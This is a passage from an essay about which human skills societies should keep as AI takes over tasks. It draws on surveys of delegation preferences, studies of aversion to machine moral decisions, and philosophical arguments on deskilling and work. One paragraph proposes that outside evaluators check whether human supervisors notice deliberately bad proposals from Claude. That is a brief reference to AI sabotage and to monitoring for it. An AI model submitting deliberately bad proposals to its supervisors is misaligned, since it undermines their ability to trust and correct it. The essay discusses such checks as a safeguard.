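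Even if people can reverse any single handover to AI, they may be unable to reverse all of them at once. Suppose a city has ten departments that use AI, and each would need eight experienced people to return to manual work. If the city employs 20 such people, any two departments could return to manual work, and someone reviewing any one department would conclude that its arrangement was safe. But if all ten depend on the same model and it fails, eight departments will not have enough experienced people to do the work manually. Someone therefore has to review the handovers as a group.

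The city also needs a working alternative. People lose skills they don't practise, so the 20 have to do some of the work regularly. A second AI supplier helps only if its product is really different, and Park's stacked delegation is a reason to check whether both suppliers have built on the same underlying model. These precautions cost money in years when nothing goes wrong, so a competitor that skips them will look more efficient.

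A handover that expires after three years ends unless somebody makes the case for renewing it, while an open-ended one continues until somebody makes the effort to end it. Renewal can easily become a formality, especially if the staff who remember the old method have left. It would be more meaningful if the city first had to run the service without the AI for a week and publish the results. Three years may be too long for a system whose maker replaces the model every few months, so a major change of model should also trigger a review.

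Outside checks are necessary because those who benefit from handing decisions to AI are badly placed to judge the results. Anthropic's own models rated how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads, and users approved of conversations that could harm them. An outside evaluator could instead measure how often Anthropic's supervisors reject Claude's proposals, and whether they notice deliberately bad ones. For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the share of national income that goes to AI, counted separately from labour and capital. They also suggest monitoring how complex laws become, since people can't easily influence rules they don't understand.

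Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more valuable the handovers a law forbids, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that bans them alone may fall behind countries that don't. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a global mechanism to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, with a way for participants to verify each other's compliance. Like the ten insurers, each company or country has a reason to hold back only if it can tell that the others are holding back too.

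## Which capacities people want to keep

A city can't keep people in practice at everything its machines do, so someone has to choose which skills to preserve. An obvious first step is to ask people what they want to keep doing themselves.

### What people say they would hand over

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. They wrote 45 tasks covering nine areas of life and showed each person one randomly chosen task from each area. They asked how much of each task the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The table gives the average answers, from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it).

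| Area of life | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Even for travel, the average answer was closer to "a moderate amount" than to "a lot". For mental health, which included keeping a journal and coping with stress, 31.8% of the answers were "none". People also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. For personal finance, 17.0% wanted to hand over the whole task and 18.7% wanted to hand over none of it.

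People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less of it, with a gap of about 0.3 points between those who were not worried at all and those who were extremely worried. A one-step difference in trust in the AI mattered about six times as much as a one-step difference in this worry. How much a task affected someone's identity or long-term well-being made no detectable difference after controlling for the other answers. Much of the reluctance therefore seems to come from doubt about whether the AI would do the task well, and could fade as AI improves.

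Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of a task while they keep control of the important decisions. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but to ask before confirming any. But when people described in their own words how the AI should work, they explicitly kept a power to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the usable answers. The share who want that power is probably higher, since nobody asked them directly who should make the final decision.

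Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers similar questions about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers who did them leaned towards automation, even after thinking about job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1%.

Workers thought more human involvement was needed than AI experts did on 47.5% of the tasks, and less on about a quarter. The researchers had asked how much collaboration each task would need to be done effectively, so the answers don't necessarily show that workers wanted to keep the work. Where workers saw more need for a person, they may have had a lower opinion of AI than the experts did.

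### Machines and moral decisions

Resistance is stronger when a decision could kill someone. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, described a child who would probably be paralysed without an operation that had a 5% chance of killing him. Some participants read that a doctor decided to operate, and others that a computer did. Even when told that the operation had succeeded, participants rated the acceptability of the computer's role at 2.71 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.43 for the doctor's. In other experiments, people also objected to machines deciding on parole and drone strikes. This seems to be partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel.

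The resistance weakens when people can compare success rates. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer to decide. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But when participants rated only one decision-maker, they found the computer no more acceptable at 95% than at 75%, although they had all read that doctors averaged 75%. Better performance seems to persuade hardly anyone unless they have to choose between the two.

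In another experiment, 64 of 100 people wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide alone. The most popular choice may not be the safest, because people who make the final decision with advice from a better machine often do worse than the machine would alone.

Later research found more varied results. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled consumer experiments with 76,142 participants and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, about a third of the gap in the successful operation. They think the aversion depends on context, is changing quickly and is often a product of how researchers study it. Another review, which MIT Sloan summarises, covered more than 160 studies. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when it seems more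 capable than a person and the decision doesn't seem to need tailoring to the individual.

People may even prefer machines for some moral work. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, report five studies in which people rated AI above humans at upholding existing moral rules, such as a ban on forced labour among a company's suppliers. They thought a machine would have no hidden motives. By contrast, several people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of who should receive a donated kidney, wanted a human to make the final decision. These findings may be compatible, since enforcing a rule differs from choosing between two patients.

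### Why wishes are an unreliable guide

People don't always act on their stated views about machines. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI advice that came with reasons swayed people's moral judgments about as much as social pressure from other humans. The experiment used only 18 dilemmas and needs repeating with more people. If the result holds, people who would never let a machine make a moral decision may still adopt its conclusion and consider the decision their own.

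People also act on this aversion. In a laboratory experiment described in *Hiding Behind Machines*, participants strongly resisted delegating tasks to an algorithm when the results affected someone else.

Workers seem to make little use of AI in the occupations where they most want automation. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations in which workers most wanted it accounted for 1.26% of the use of the chatbot Claude around the start of 2025. This is imperfect evidence, because some of those occupations may be small, or the chatbot may not have been able to do their work. Using AI may also change how much people want to delegate. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to hand over more of it, which could be because using it had reassured them or because they had liked the idea from the start.

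Even if people always did as they said, their wishes wouldn't show which capacities are worth keeping. Learning came third in the table, with fewer than 10% of answers refusing any automation. Some respondents may have been thinking of AI as a patient tutor, but a student who has it do her exercises learns little from them. People may also know what they want for themselves without seeing the combined effect of everyone wanting it. For example, each resident of a city may be happy to forget how to drive, assuming that somebody else will remember.

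### Backup, check, or part of a good life

There are at least three reasons to keep a capacity that a machine has surpassed:

- **As a backup.** The machine may break down, or its owner may withdraw it, and somebody then has to do the work.
- **As a check.** People may need the capacity in order to tell whether the machine is doing well and to correct it.
- **For its own sake.** Exercising the capacity may be part of a good life, however well the machine performs.

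People may want to keep a capacity as a backup for machines, as a way to check them, or because using it is part of a good life. A machine that never failed would remove the need for a backup. People might still need to check it, because they can disagree about what counts as failure, and playing the cello would be just as enjoyable. The reasons also differ in who needs to keep the capacity. A few trained people can be a backup for a whole city, but people who want a capacity as part of a good life have to keep it themselves.

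An airliner's two pilots usually serve as both the backup to the autopilot and the check on it, and these roles need different skills. The pilots must be able to fly by hand if the autopilot disconnects, and to notice a false airspeed reading while the autopilot is still flying. The second skill seems to fade faster, so an airline that trained only hand-flying would neglect the one that needs more practice. Enjoying flying may also matter to pilots, but they can fly for pleasure outside work, and their enjoyment gives passengers no reason to accept more risk.

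In driving, the reasons for keeping human capacities apply to three separate groups. Reserve drivers would be the backup in an emergency. The people who check a robotaxi company are mostly statisticians with access to its crash records, who could do this without ever having held a licence. The third group is people who love driving.

A hospital can check many of a machine's diagnoses against a biopsy or the patient's later health. Someone still has to notice when the machine has the wrong information, for example because nobody recorded a drug the patient is taking, and that usually takes a person who can diagnose. The hospital also needs a backup for when the computers are down. But a doctor's love of diagnosis doesn't entitle her to keep doing it if she misses tumours that the machine would have found.

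If a machine advises a family to stop their father's treatment, they can check its medical facts, but they need moral judgment, their own or somebody else's, to assess its moral advice. In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* found that people expected machine advisers to lean towards utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total consequences, and distrusted advisers who did. Whether or not that distrust is wise, a person needs some moral views of her own to choose between advisers. People who had lost the ability to make moral judgments couldn't tell if the machine's advice had got worse.

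There is also a strong case for keeping moral judgment for its own sake, because some moral acts lose their point when a machine does them. If a man has an AI decide that he owes his sister an apology, write it and send it, he has hardly apologized to her, even if the message is well written.

Self-government, the capacity of citizens to run their common affairs, has to be spread more widely than driving skill to serve as both a backup and a check on power. A small reserve of drivers is enough to evacuate a city, but if only 200 officials still understood how to govern a country, they would be its rulers. Whether politics is also part of a good life is disputed. Aristotle thought it was, while many people would be happy to take no part in it. Even they have a reason to stay capable of governing, because citizens who can't govern can't take power back from the people or machines that do.

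### How moral skill might be lost

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor considered how technology could erode moral judgment. She adapted an old argument about factories, where machines made craftsmen's skills worthless and the skills died out. Following Aristotle, she holds that moral skill also comes from practice. Comforting a grieving friend takes good intentions, but also the ability to notice what she needs and to know when to stop talking. People learn this by doing it, often badly at first. If machines take over the situations where people practise, good character may become harder to develop, even if the machines behave perfectly.

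Vallor gives the examples of automated weapons, new media and care robots. Officers who no longer decide when to use force would get less practice at judging when it is justified. People who constantly divide their attention between screens may get worse at attending to one another. A family that leaves an elderly mother's care to a robot may miss the chance to learn patience and empathy by looking after her.

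Vallor allows that technology could instead improve moral skills, and her title mentions both possibilities. A robot that lifts the mother out of bed at night might leave her daughter rested enough to be kind in the morning. An adviser that gives reasons might teach people to reason better, as a thoughtful colleague can. But Vallor worried that market and cultural pressures weren't pushing designers in that direction.

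The argument's main weakness is a lack of evidence. Researchers can count how often a pilot misses an assigned speed, but they have no agreed test of moral skill, and nobody has shown that people lose this skill when machines handle some of the situations that call for it. Moral practice is also much harder to automate away than hand-flying, because a person who leaves her emails to an AI still has to deal with neighbours, children and colleagues.

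People seem most willing to give machines routine moral work, such as applying settled rules, but this may be the work beginners learn from. A junior manager who checks suppliers for forced labour learns what it looks like and how people hide it. If a machine does all the checking, she may reach a senior post without learning to recognise cases the rules don't cover.

### Would it be good to give up work?

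Most people exercise their skills mainly in paid work, so widespread automation could leave them with much less practice. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher, the critic of algocracy, nevertheless welcomes the end of most work. He argues that paid work is bad for many people and getting worse. Employers control how workers spend their days, many jobs are insecure and badly paid, and work spreads into evenings and weekends. Individual workers can't easily escape these conditions, because they need the income and compete with others who accept them. If machines could produce what people need, and people still received a share of it, he thinks they would be better off without most jobs.

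Danaher is more worried about automation outside work. If machines also make the scientific discoveries and solve the moral and political problems, people's actions may no longer have much effect, and people could become passive. He prefers a world in which people devote themselves to games, in a broad sense he takes from the philosopher Bernard Suits. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she chooses to use clubs because she wants the difficulty. A machine that plays better golf doesn't spoil her game. In such a world, people could go on developing skills, making friends and admiring excellence.

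One reply is that work gives people more than money and skill. In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. Choirs and sports clubs can provide most of these, but contribution is harder to replace. A woman who rescues injured climbers and a woman who climbs for sport may be equally skilled, but only the rescuer does something other people need. If a drone does rescues better, she can't regain that contribution by pretending she is still needed. She could still contribute in ways that depend on her being a person, such as bringing up a child or coaching a team, though perhaps not everyone would find a role like that.

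Evidence about people without jobs supports neither side clearly. In the early 1930s, researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and struggled to say how they spent their days. But they were poor and had wanted to keep their jobs, whereas many retired people with decent pensions live well without work.

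The workers Shao and colleagues surveyed mostly wanted something less drastic. When they favoured automation, their most common reason, given in 69% of cases, was to free time for more valuable work. Danaher could reply that people who depend on wages would naturally say this.

His case is strongest for capacities that people keep for their own sake, since games can preserve those. It is weaker for capacities kept as backups or checks. Champion golfers can't take over a hospital's diagnoses, and researchers on gradual disempowerment warn that people whose labour nobody needs may lose influence over the institutions that pay them. A society could accept most of his argument and still pay some people to stay in practice at work that machines do better.

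### Practice, schooling and reserved decisions

The most direct way to keep a skill is to set aside time to use it, as airlines do when pilots fly by hand in a simulator. But practice on real cases can harm the people involved. The earlier figures were 95% accuracy for a machine that reads scans and 90% for a person. At those rates, a hospital that has doctors read 50 of every 1,000 scans alone should expect five errors on those scans instead of 2.5.

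A better arrangement is for the doctor to write down her own reading of the 50 scans before she sees the machine's. The hospital then follows the machine's reading unless she can point to a specific fault in it. The patients lose little or nothing, the doctor gets practice and feedback, and the hospital gets a running record of how well she still reads scans. At five minutes each, the 50 readings take about four hours of her time for every 1,000 scans.

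Schools can build a capacity before people start delegating it. They can't teach everything, and one useful test for what to teach is whether an adult could learn the skill after finding she needed it. Most people could relearn long division in an afternoon. Reading, weighing evidence and arguing with someone who disagrees take years to learn, and people need them to judge almost any machine's advice, so schools have much more reason to spend time on them.

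People could reserve some decisions for themselves, however well machines make them. A town might let an AI draft its budget but have councillors vote first on how much priority to give schools and roads. If they saw the draft first, they might just approve it. Reserving a decision makes little sense for emergency braking. It makes most sense when many people need to keep the capacity to decide, as with self-government, or when the decision belongs to one person, as with the choice of a career, which Mill and Raz would protect.

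These measures take money or time, and who should pay depends on why people want to keep the capacity. Everyone who relies on a hospital or an airline benefits from its backups and checks, so the service should bear the cost and pass it on to its users through prices or taxes. A regulator has to require all competitors to maintain these safeguards, or a company that lets its skills lapse will undercut the rest. People who keep up a skill for pleasure, such as flying gliders, can reasonably pay for it themselves. But if machines take over most skilled work, hobbies may be the only place left to exercise skill, and there would be a case for subsidising workshops and orchestras as many towns already subsidise libraries.

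Workers can lose the parts of a job they value without having agreed to it. An employer might automate the work a designer enjoys and leave her to check the machine's output all day. The employer saves money, but she loses the satisfaction and the skill. She should have a say in what the machine takes over, because she knows which parts of the work keep her competent and which are merely tedious.

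Who chooses which capacities to keep should also depend on the reason for keeping them. A person is the best judge of what she wants to do for its own sake. Public authorities should decide how many reserve drivers a city needs, since no resident can decide that alone. They should take advice from people who don't profit from the answer, because the company that sells the driverless cars has an interest in answering "none". Citizens should vote on which public decisions to reserve for themselves, and vote again every few years as the machines change.

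People not yet born have no say in which skills the present generation gives up, and they won't miss a skill they never saw anyone use. A generation that drops a skill should at least make it possible to recover. Films and manuals preserve part of a skill, but surgeons and pilots learn much of what they know by practising under experienced colleagues. If a skill would take decades to rebuild, it may be worth paying a few people to keep practising it and to train their successors.
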